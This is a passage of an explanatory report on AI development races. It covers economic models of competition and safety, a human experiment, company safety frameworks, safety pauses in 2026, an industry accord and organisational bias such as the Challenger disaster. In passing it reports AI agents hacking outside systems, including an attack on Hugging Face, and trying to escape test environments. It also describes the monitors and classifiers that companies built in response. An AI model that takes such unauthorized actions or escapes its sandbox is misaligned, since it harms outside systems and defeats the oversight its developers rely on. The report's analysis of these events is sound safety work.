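Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row. A team that doesn't know where it stands gains little from a small cut in safety, and it bears the extra risk whenever it would have won anyway. A team that knows a rival is right behind it has a much stronger reason to cut safety.

When each team knows only its own capability, strong teams expect to win and stay careful, while weak teams take risks. A careless team therefore wins only if every team is weak, which becomes less likely as teams join. With *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%. At low values of *μ*, extra teams raise the risk here too.

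In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI developers were close to complete ignorance, the safest case in their model, because nobody knew how hard the problem was or which route would work. Companies now publish benchmark scores with their AI systems, so that case is probably no longer achievable.

### When only the careless firm suffers

A disaster in this model ruins everybody, but many real failures don't. If one company's AI leaks its customers' records, its rivals may gain the customers. Suppose the leader's failure would ruin only the leader and give the runner-up the whole prize. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.3, waiting is then worth 1 − *s* to the runner-up, and overtaking is worth *s* − 0.3. The leader can keep its safety as high as 0.65 before the runner-up would do better by overtaking, compared with 0.3 when the disaster is shared. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic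 Risk* (2025) reaches a matching conclusion about shared disasters, finding that a catastrophe that would strike both racers cancels out when each decides whether to move.

Competition can still lower safety effort when developers bear the risk themselves. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models pairs of developers who race through many rounds towards a large prize, with a smaller payment in each round. Safe developers pay a cost and move at speed 1. Unsafe developers avoid the cost and move at a higher speed *v*, but a setback wipes out their gains with probability *p*. They also earn nothing in a round if others discover their unsafe work. In a simulated population of 100, developers tend to copy whoever is earning more rather than calculate their best move.

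If the prize is close, it matters far more than the payments along the way. Two safe developers split it. Two unsafe developers also split it, but they get there *v* times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − *p*, so each does (1 − *p*)*v* times as well. Safety is better for the pair if (1 − *p*)*v* is below 1, which means

*p* > 1 − 1/*v*.

But an unsafe developer who meets a safe one takes the whole prize. If a developer meets both kinds equally often, safety earns half a prize plus nothing, while carelessness earns (1 − *p*)*v* times one and a half prizes. Safety spreads only if

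*p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*).

For *v* = 1.5, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, because developers would do better if they all developed safely, yet unsafe development takes over. They find that regulation helps in this range. Above 78%, developers are careful without regulation, while below 33% it lowers welfare, because everyone does better by moving fast and accepting the setbacks.

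The advice changes if the prize is distant, because the payments in each round then matter more than winning and safety tends to spread by itself. Han and colleagues find a range in which developers are more careful than is good for them, so encouraging risk would raise welfare. With more than two developers and a close prize, the dilemma zone grows until safety doesn't spread unaided at any level of risk.

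"Welfare" here means the developers' average payoff. In the model, regulation lowers welfare when the chance of losing everything is 30%. That result may be reasonable if the loss is a failed product, but it would be absurd if the setback also killed bystanders. Han and colleagues also tested a version in which the racers share the setback. The thresholds for a close prize did not change, but that version still leaves out everyone who isn't racing. Their warning about harmful regulation therefore applies to risks that developers bear themselves.

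### Rivals that can respond to each other

People often describe an AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject this view in *Against racing to AGI*, arguing that racing is against a racer's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side wants to break an agreement to slow down even if it is sure that the other will keep it. But if racing benefits a side only when its rival also races, a believable promise to slow down may be enough to prevent a race.

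Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that whether competition lowers safety effort depends on how dangerous racing is. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance their capabilities, from 0 to 1, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*. Once the more advanced firm's capability exceeds safety knowledge, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. The firms' only form of safety effort is giving up capability by "pacing", which means advancing no faster than safety knowledge does.

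A firm's profits grow at a rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at a rate *β* with its rival's. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). If a leading firm slows down while its rival keeps racing, it gives up a larger amount, (1 − *g*)*α*, because the rival's progress continues to reduce its profits. In the simplest version, the disaster rate is constant whenever the leader is ahead of safety, and these two quantities are the thresholds for that rate.

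With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the risk thresholds are 0.5 and 1 per unit of time. Below 0.5, pacing is unstable because each firm gains by racing even if the other holds back. Above 1, constant racing is unstable because a leader would slow down even against a rival that always races. Between the thresholds, both pacing and constant racing are stable, and each firm does what it expects the other to do. Faster safety research lowers the thresholds. At *g* = 0.9 they are 0.1 and 0.2, so at a risk of 0.3, where only racing was stable before, pacing can now be stable and constant racing cannot.

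The firms count only their own lost profits, so they may not slow down even when the risk is far too large for the public. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms counted the wider losses too.

Fudenberg and Koh also reach a different conclusion about information. Suppose a firm can hide its progress for six months, until it deploys a model. With *g* = 0.5, a firm that secretly races during that time gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can react. In the middle range of risk, pacing becomes impossible if the rival's discovery is delayed long enough. They therefore favour openness about internal models, for example through outside evaluators who work inside the company.

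Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of rivals makes a race more dangerous. This is compatible with Fudenberg and Koh's result because Armstrong's teams choose once and cannot respond to each other, so they can use the knowledge that a rival is close only to decide how much safety to cut. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish a rival that speeds up, but only if they can see it speeding up. Publishing capabilities could therefore help hold together an agreement to slow down, but could make matters worse without one.

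### The number of firms and the size of the prize

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) vary the number of firms in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, whereas *Cooperating against Catastrophe* always has two. Their firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms moves resources from safety to speed and makes disaster more likely if AGI arrives.

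When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Suppose, for illustration, that safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner, and that there is a 30% chance of a disaster that costs every firm 300. Winning then has an expected value of 70 − 90 = −20. But a firm that drops out while the others continue still faces the expected loss of 90, without the expected gain of 70. Firms would still race "because other firms are racing," Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the authors' policy school.

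Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. The same critical number determines whether they can also make it safer. In an industry with few firms they can, because each firm can invest more in both speed and safety. Limiting computing power in such an industry could therefore reduce safety.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify competitive pressure. In the model, three companies go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When they race, they spend half their computing power on capability research, take 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and run a 6% risk.

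Gan explains the gap by asking how much an extra month of delay must reduce the danger before a company accepts it. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points in cumulative hazard is enough to offset receiving the profits a month later. A racing company counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, which triples the required reduction to 0.75 points. It also risks losing the prize to a rival, which adds 7.5 points. The total is about 8.3 points, or 33 times what the common rule requires.

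These figures are much less reliable than they look. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed the 50% research share. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would choose that share. The calculation therefore shows how strong competitive pressure would have to be to produce such a race, but not whether the pressure is that strong. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest accounts for an average of 44% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, down from 65%.

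Some of Gan's comparisons are still useful for showing the direction of an effect. Making the prize half as sensitive to arrival time cuts research from 50% to 8% of computing power and the risk from 75% to 49%, which supports the objection that a less lopsided market would be safer. If every company raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk falls only to about 54%, because the companies respond to the lower danger by racing harder.

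One careful company also has a limited effect. If it slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as a rule for everyone would bring. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that a believable commitment by one firm would lead others to slow down. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small step by slowing down if the prize is large compared with the rest of their business, and by speeding up if the prize is small.

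### What people do in a simulated race

All these models depend on assumptions about how competitors choose. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports an experiment with real people. The 340 participants who completed it were recruited online, and each played a company racing one rival to develop a technology.

In every round, each player chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. Safe development earned 1 point against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one, while unsafe development earned 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the player who got furthest won 100 points, or 50 in a tie.

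Unsafe choices carried a private risk. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player in the 60% group who chose unsafe in half the rounds therefore faced a 30% risk.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected each person's willingness to take risks, measured earlier with a choice of gambles, to predict unsafe play. The data supported neither prediction. Unsafe play was common and almost equally frequent at both risk levels.

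The researchers added the 10% group afterwards, because an updated model predicted clearer differences at low risk. That group did play unsafe more often, according to the test statistics and the fitted model, so people took some account of the risk. One caption in the paper gives the opposite result.

The rules may explain part of the null result. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays safe. A player who also plays safe throughout ties and earns 59 points. A player who plays one unsafe round wins the whole prize and earns 110.4 points if no setback occurs, and the risk of a setback is only 7% in the 60% group and 10% in the 90% group. The expected payoffs are about 103 and 99 points, so the difference between the groups hardly matters to someone who plays unsafe only as often as needed to win.

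Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, so these findings are exploratory. The clearest pattern was that players copied their rivals. In a regression without interaction effects, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had played unsafe. In the analysis planned in advance, which allows for differences between pairs, the estimate is smaller and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

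The evidence that falling behind tempts people to take risks, as the paper's title suggests, is weaker. This may well be true, but the experiment supports it only tentatively. In one version of the regression, each step a player was ahead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but only if both players had just played safe. This effect is not statistically significant when the regression leaves out the player's first-round choice. Among players who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, the estimate is that those ahead were more likely to play unsafe again.

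The experiment also can't show that competition causes unsafe play, because every participant had a rival. It needed a comparison group whose members developed the technology alone, for the same payments and at the same risk. Unsafe play paid more in every round, so some participants might have chosen it even without a race.

Firms differ from these players in ways that could make the effect stronger or weaker. They employ lawyers, answer to regulators, have reputations to protect, and can spend weeks on a decision that a player made within two minutes. They also have far more at stake, and much of the harm from their failures may fall on other people, which the game left out. The experiment suggests that people tend to cut corners when they see others do so, but it provides little evidence of how often companies do the same.

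The players also saw each other's choices after every round. A company usually sees only a rival's launches and has to guess how much testing came before them, so it may cut its own safety work because it wrongly believes the rival has done the same.

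## How competition has affected safety work at AI companies

A company may cut a safety test from two months to one week because of competition, or because it automated the test, lost the people who ran it, or decided that most of it was a waste of time. Competition caused the cut only if the company would have tested for longer without close rivals, and outsiders can rarely find that out directly.

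Outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence to judge whether competition has reduced a company's safety work. The company may say that it did less because of its rivals, its written rules may allow it to do less if its rivals do, or it may cut a test short just before a rival's launch. But a company might blame its rivals even when its reason was to save money, because that sounds better. A written rule shows how a company expects to respond to competition, but the situation it covers may never arise. And launches are so frequent that some will coincide by chance. If a company's rivals together release a model every two weeks, each of its own launches falls within about a week of one of theirs.

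### Safety rules that depend on rivals

In their published safety frameworks, the leading AI companies list the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they promise to have ready when a model reaches those capabilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all made some of these promises depend on what their competitors do.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and its safeguards would have to stay more protective than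 the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause.

Some of these conditions are weaker than they sound. Suppose a rival's unprotected model raises the yearly chance of a serious attack from 1% to 10%, and an unprotected OpenAI model would then raise it to 11%. OpenAI could reasonably call the extra percentage point small, even if it would never have caused the jump to 10%. OpenAI could also easily be more protective than a rival that has no safeguards. The promise of a public announcement is more useful, because OpenAI would break that promise if it used the clause quietly.

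In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August the company was rewriting it, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Google DeepMind's condition was broader than OpenAI's, which applies only after a rival has released something dangerous. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind argued that some safeguards do society much less good unless every relevant developer applies them. It warned that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted something similar, so it could do less simply because they had not.

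Anthropic has changed its position the most. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, earlier versions of the company's policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that promise in February 2026. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

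In the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

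Anthropic's recommendations for AI developers can differ considerably from its own commitments. For AI that could replace a company's entire research staff, it recommends that developers be able to argue strongly that even groups backed by the most powerful states would gain little from stealing the model. Anthropic promises to complete ambitious research projects on such security, but does not guarantee that it will reach that level.

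An appendix sets out what Anthropic promises in relation to its competitors. In the table below, a "highly capable" model is one that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or that comes with a dramatic acceleration of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no rival is close to one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
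| Every rival that has a highly capable model, or soon will, has strong safeguards | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
| A rival has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Rivals are close, and at least one of them has weak safeguards | No promise to delay, though Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause |

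Anthropic does not list the last situation, but it follows from what the other three leave out, and it has the greatest competitive pressure. The promise in the top row resembles the choice of the leading team in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, where the size of the team's lead limits how safe it can be. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

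This revision is the best evidence that competition has weakened a safety promise, because Anthropic changed the rule and named competition as a reason. It is weaker evidence that competition has reduced actual safety work, since Anthropic rewrote the rule in anticipation of a situation it fears but says "has not yet arisen". Anthropic had also found lists of required controls too rigid, and says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests and safeguards future models will need. Since April 2026, the policy has also explicitly allowed Anthropic to pause whenever it thinks fit.

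The old promise may also have been weaker than it looked. The 2024 version already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. In the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader pointed out that an early explanation of such policies had discussed escape clauses and relied mainly on government action. Another replied that it would be odd to promise a delay "if needed" but mean only if everyone else delayed too.

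### Shorter tests and late reports

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that OpenAI published its 2025 risk framework shortly after reports that it had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4 in 2023. People familiar with the testing told the Financial Times that some testers now had only days instead of several months, and linked this to pressure to keep OpenAI's competitive edge. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

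These accounts of the company's motives come from insiders, so they are better evidence than a coincidence of dates, but they do not show how much safety was lost. A few days of automated testing could find more faults than a month of manual testing. Comparing the two would require knowing which tests OpenAI dropped and which problems turned up after launch.

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that OpenAI had given its staff nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o because executives wanted to launch it before Google's annual developer conference. The staff reportedly worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check their results. OpenAI presented the model on 13 May 2024, the day before the conference opened. If the report is right, OpenAI based its testing deadline on the date of Google's conference and would probably have tested the model for longer if the conference had been later.

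Late or missing safety reports are harder to link to competition. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a summary of the model's tests and limitations, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a separate safety report. Google said its first release was experimental, and OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable. Neither company cited competition. A company may also finish its tests before launch and write them up afterwards. But until it publishes the report, outsiders can't check the tests of a model the public is already using.

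In September 2026, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The executives may have been in a hurry, but they may also have had too much confidence in the company's safeguards.

Companies also relax their rules for reasons that have little to do with rivals. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between its comprehensive tests from three months to six. Anthropic (2026) lists the change on its policy page, where it also admits that it finished one round of tests three days late. The company said that the shorter interval had led to rushed work and that teams had tested often at the expense of testing thoroughly. Without that explanation, the change might well look like a concession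 to competition.

### The pauses of summer 2026

In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped work that their rivals were continuing, so competitive pressure does not always keep leading companies from stopping.

On 7 August, OpenAI said that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and the early evidence about Astra.

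Anthropic followed on 31 August with an account of its own pauses. It had stopped some evaluations and training after its models broke into real systems during tests. The two companies' pauses covered different kinds of work:

| Company | Work it paused | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August |
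| OpenAI | Many research jobs involving Astra or cyber capabilities | Until each meets tougher security requirements |
| Anthropic | Outside partners' cyber evaluations of unreleased models | About a month at most; resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Its own cyber evaluations of unreleased models | Briefly |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks; some still paused on 31 August |

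Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) gives the details of OpenAI's pauses. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns. OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing once a model reached the critical threshold. It kept that commitment even though several strong rivals were close behind, and it paused before it was certain that Astra had reached the threshold. This is good evidence that a written rule can withstand competitive pressure, at least for a few weeks.

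OpenAI said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. It used the time to harden its research systems. It also introduced monitoring that alerts its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of worrying activity by a model, and pauses the work automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic built a classifier that recognises attempts to escape a test environment, blocks them, ends the task and alerts a person.

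Little is known about how much these measures cost. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin. If that applied to a whole training run with $100 million of computing, the monitoring would add $20 million. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of a company post, reports that OpenAI later described its pause as having a competitive cost, but gives no figure. The delay to Astra was not very long, since a public version was available by November.

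Anthropic's pauses also show how little outsiders can infer about a rival's safety effort. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in mid-August Anthropic still maintained that its guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Less than two weeks later, the public learned that Anthropic had paused some training too. The company told Axios that it had wanted time to deploy real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). A competitor that believed the earlier statement would have overestimated how fast Anthropic was moving.

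Competition may even have encouraged the pauses. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes the companies as competing to appear the most attentive to safety, without slowing so much that customers leave for a more capable model. Both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of at least $1 trillion, and a second serious incident could have hurt either sale. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said the company would delay its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". Meanwhile, it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

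Both companies had discovered serious incidents in July, so each had its own reason to pause, and it can't be assumed that one paused because the other did. The timing also reduced the competitive disadvantage of pausing, because neither company stopped while its main rival continued at full speed. Pausing for six months before any accident, while rivals carried on, would be a harder test of a company's willingness to stop, and neither company has done that.

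Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, called the changes a good first step. He told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

### Proposals to slow every company together

Anthropic uses "pacing" in two senses. Within a company, it means putting safety before speed when the two conflict. Across the field, it means a process that keeps companies from undercutting each other's safety. For this, Anthropic wants industry and government to coordinate in a way that others can verify.

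In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow the most advanced AI development if necessary. Nolan counts more than 1,100 signatories, and Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* gives nearly 1,400. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed the letter within hours.

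The letter was a request to government, so signing it required little and did not oblige any company to slow down. The signatures still show that many people in the industry would welcome a shared limit, which fits the theory that competition is pushing them to go faster than they would like. But some signatories may only have wanted to look responsible after a difficult month.

Some technology investors call talk of a slowdown an attempt at regulatory capture, in which established firms shape regulation to keep out competitors. Some also fear for open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. Platformer's columnist, who discloses having a fiancé at Anthropic, replies that although a slowdown may be bad for investors' portfolios, the current pace may be worse for everyone else.

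The claim that safety rules protect leading companies from competition is more convincing for some rules than others. If every developer had to spend $50 million a year on safety reports, that would be 0.1% of the revenue of a company earning $50 billion and half the revenue of one earning $100 million. Such a rule would protect the leaders even if it was not meant to. Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens for this reason. A limit on how fast the most capable models may advance would instead slow the leaders and give smaller firms time to catch up. The leaders could still benefit if the government also let them decide who may enter the market.

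Amodei set out a more detailed plan in November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed legislation that would require the leading companies to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their offices. The law would also let the government block risky training. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though Amodei does not want a general pause.

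The waiting period addresses competitive pressure by making domestic rivals wait too, so a company that used the time for testing would not fall behind them. It would last four to six times as long as OpenAI's two-week pause. Foreign rivals are a problem because an American law would not make them wait. Enforcement would depend largely on the evaluators inside each company, because outsiders rarely see how a company uses an unreleased model. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, called the plan "regulatory capture".

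OpenAI has argued for shared rules because a company that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. In September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It later proposed a series of capability thresholds, with developers showing at each one that their safeguards are adequate before going further. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* notes that OpenAI did not specify the exact threshold or what a developer must do to pass. Companies could therefore all support the proposal while expecting very different rules.

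The most formal agreement so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor the models' capabilities and alignment, and keep them from hacking other systems
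- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary and adds no regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. He also planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

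The four layers are a sensible way to get a known design built correctly. A team whose only job is to check the controls might have found the open internet connection in Anthropic's evaluations. But a company that skimps on the checks faces no penalty, and Gan points out that the accord does not require anyone to publish the audit results. A careful company therefore can't easily tell whether its rivals are doing the same work.

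The accord also sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, if the audits make safety research more productive, companies race faster, which cancels 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk. The signatories acknowledge that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law. Gan notes that this would make the controls binding but still let each company choose its own speed. An agreement on speed would raise legal questions, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves. Even the accord's regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns.

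## How organisations misjudge their own safety

Even if AI companies agreed to develop AI at the same pace and paid every employee to put safety first, one of them could still release a dangerous system because its staff mistakenly believed it was safe. Organisational bias is a systematic form of this error, in which an organisation's beliefs about its own safety tend to be wrong in the same direction.

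One way to tell bias from bad incentives is to ask whether the mistake would persist if the company paid everyone to be safe. In the invented payments example, the contractor who left out the approval step to save a week would build it if safety paid better. The manager who reads in a status report that approval is complete would still do nothing, because nothing seems to need fixing. The test is imperfect because the new pay might lead the manager to check the report. But nobody can check everything, and people tend to skip whatever they feel sure about.

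### How a damaged seal became acceptable on the space shuttle

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Engineers had known for years that these joints had a problem.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan reconstructed those years in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and introduced two ideas to explain them. Normalisation of deviance occurs when people see a departure from what the design predicted, decide that it is acceptable, and then judge the next departure against this looser standard. Structural secrecy occurs when an organisation's division of labour and reporting rules keep people from learning what their colleagues know, even though nobody is hiding anything.

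The contractor Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's boosters in segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup. The design didn't allow for any damage to the rings. In November 1981, after the shuttle's second flight, engineers found that hot gas had eaten about a twentieth of an inch into one of them. Tests on deliberately cut rings suggested that a ring could lose nearly twice as much and still seal, so the engineers accepted the risk and the flights continued.

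In 1982, NASA stopped counting the second O-ring in the shuttle's booster joints as a reliable backup, because the joints could open slightly under pressure. It then waived its own requirement for a backup. Damage to the rings became common from 1984 onwards. Each time, the shuttle came home, and the engineers could point to earlier flights that had survived similar damage. They came to expect the erosion that had surprised them in 1981.

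In January 1985, after the coldest launch yet, engineers found soot between the two rings, which meant gas had got past the first. Later that year they found that gas had burned through the first ring in a different joint and damaged the second. NASA imposed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for every flight that followed.

Challenger's launch was forecast to be far colder than any earlier one. The evening before, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the booster joints reached at least 53°F (12°C), the lowest joint temperature on any earlier flight. NASA's booster managers objected that the evidence was inconclusive, since gas had also got past a sealing ring at 75°F (24°C). Thiokol's managers conferred privately, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. The officials with final authority over the launch never heard about the disagreement.

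The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the data were clearer than they had seemed that evening. All four flights with joints at 63°F or below had damaged rings, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. The engineers had concentrated on the flights with damage, but the pattern shows up only when the undamaged flights are included.

The shuttle's record of 24 flights without losing a crew was also much weaker evidence of safety than it appeared. If each launch had a 4% chance of disaster, 24 successes in a row would still happen 38% of the time, and even with a 10% chance they would happen 8% of the time. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission, found that NASA's managers put the risk at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. He compared the reasoning about the rings to Russian roulette, because surviving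 the first shot doesn't make the next one safer.

Vaughan found that NASA's managers had followed the agency's procedures for accepting risk, rather than knowingly gambling with lives to keep to a schedule, as many people had concluded. Years of pressure over schedules and budgets had shaped what those procedures allowed. Bad incentives are harder to rule out on the evening before the launch, when a contractor changed its advice after NASA, its main customer, objected. But the objection seemed reasonable to NASA's managers only because, over four years of flights, they had come to see some damage as normal.

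### Plans that leave too little time for checking

Organisations also underestimate how long safe work will take. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction* (1979). They argued that people estimate how long a project will take by imagining its steps, and neglect how long similar ones took. These steps rarely include illness, a broken tool or a fault that takes a fortnight to find.

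In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked psychology students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days, or 49 if everything went as badly as it could, but they took 55.

Overruns are especially bad for safety because testing usually comes last, so it can be cut short without anyone deciding to cut it. Suppose a company plans ten weeks to build a model's safeguards and four weeks to test them before a fixed launch date. If building takes 30% longer, one week of testing is left. If the company overruns by the same percentage as the students did, the launch date arrives before testing begins.

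Some plans are deliberately optimistic, though. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002) found in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* that costs exceeded the estimates in almost nine out of ten transport projects, and that the estimates had not improved in 70 years. They argued that honest forecasters would have learned from past errors, so promoters were probably understating costs to win approval. If a company's planners are honestly mistaken, it can replace their guess with the average for past projects, but if they are trying to win approval, it has to change what they gain from approval. Setting a fixed length for the test instead of a fixed launch date would help in both cases.

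### Groups that stop arguing

The psychologist Irving Janis proposed in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972) that close-knit groups can value agreement so highly that they stop examining their plans. Members keep doubts to themselves, take silence for consent, and pressure anyone who dissents. His best-known case is the failed American-backed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, which President Kennedy's advisers approved with little challenge.

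The evidence for groupthink, a popular explanation for bad decisions, is rather weak. Janis, who proposed the theory, chose his cases knowing how they had turned out, so he may have noticed conformity in the failures and overlooked it in the successes. In *Assessing Political Group Dynamics*, Tetlock and colleagues (1992) had raters score historical accounts of such decisions on a standard set of statements. Poor procedures, such as a leader announcing a preference early, predicted the symptoms of groupthink, but close-knit groups and stressful situations, which are central to Janis's theory, did not. In *Revisiting the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam Decisions 25 Years Later*, Kramer (1998) re-examined the Bay of Pigs decision using newly released records and concluded that Kennedy's political calculations explained more than a wish for harmony did.

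On the evening before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers argued openly against launching, and their managers overruled them. That evening's decision, at least, doesn't seem to have been groupthink, though people often cite Challenger as an example of it too.

Silence can also come from fear. An engineer who says nothing because OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October would speak up if their job were no longer at risk. Someone affected by groupthink would still say nothing, because they have talked themselves out of their doubts. A company that wants to hear objections can reduce conformity by asking for written views before a meeting, but it also has to convince people that objecting is safe.

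### When the most optimistic team decides

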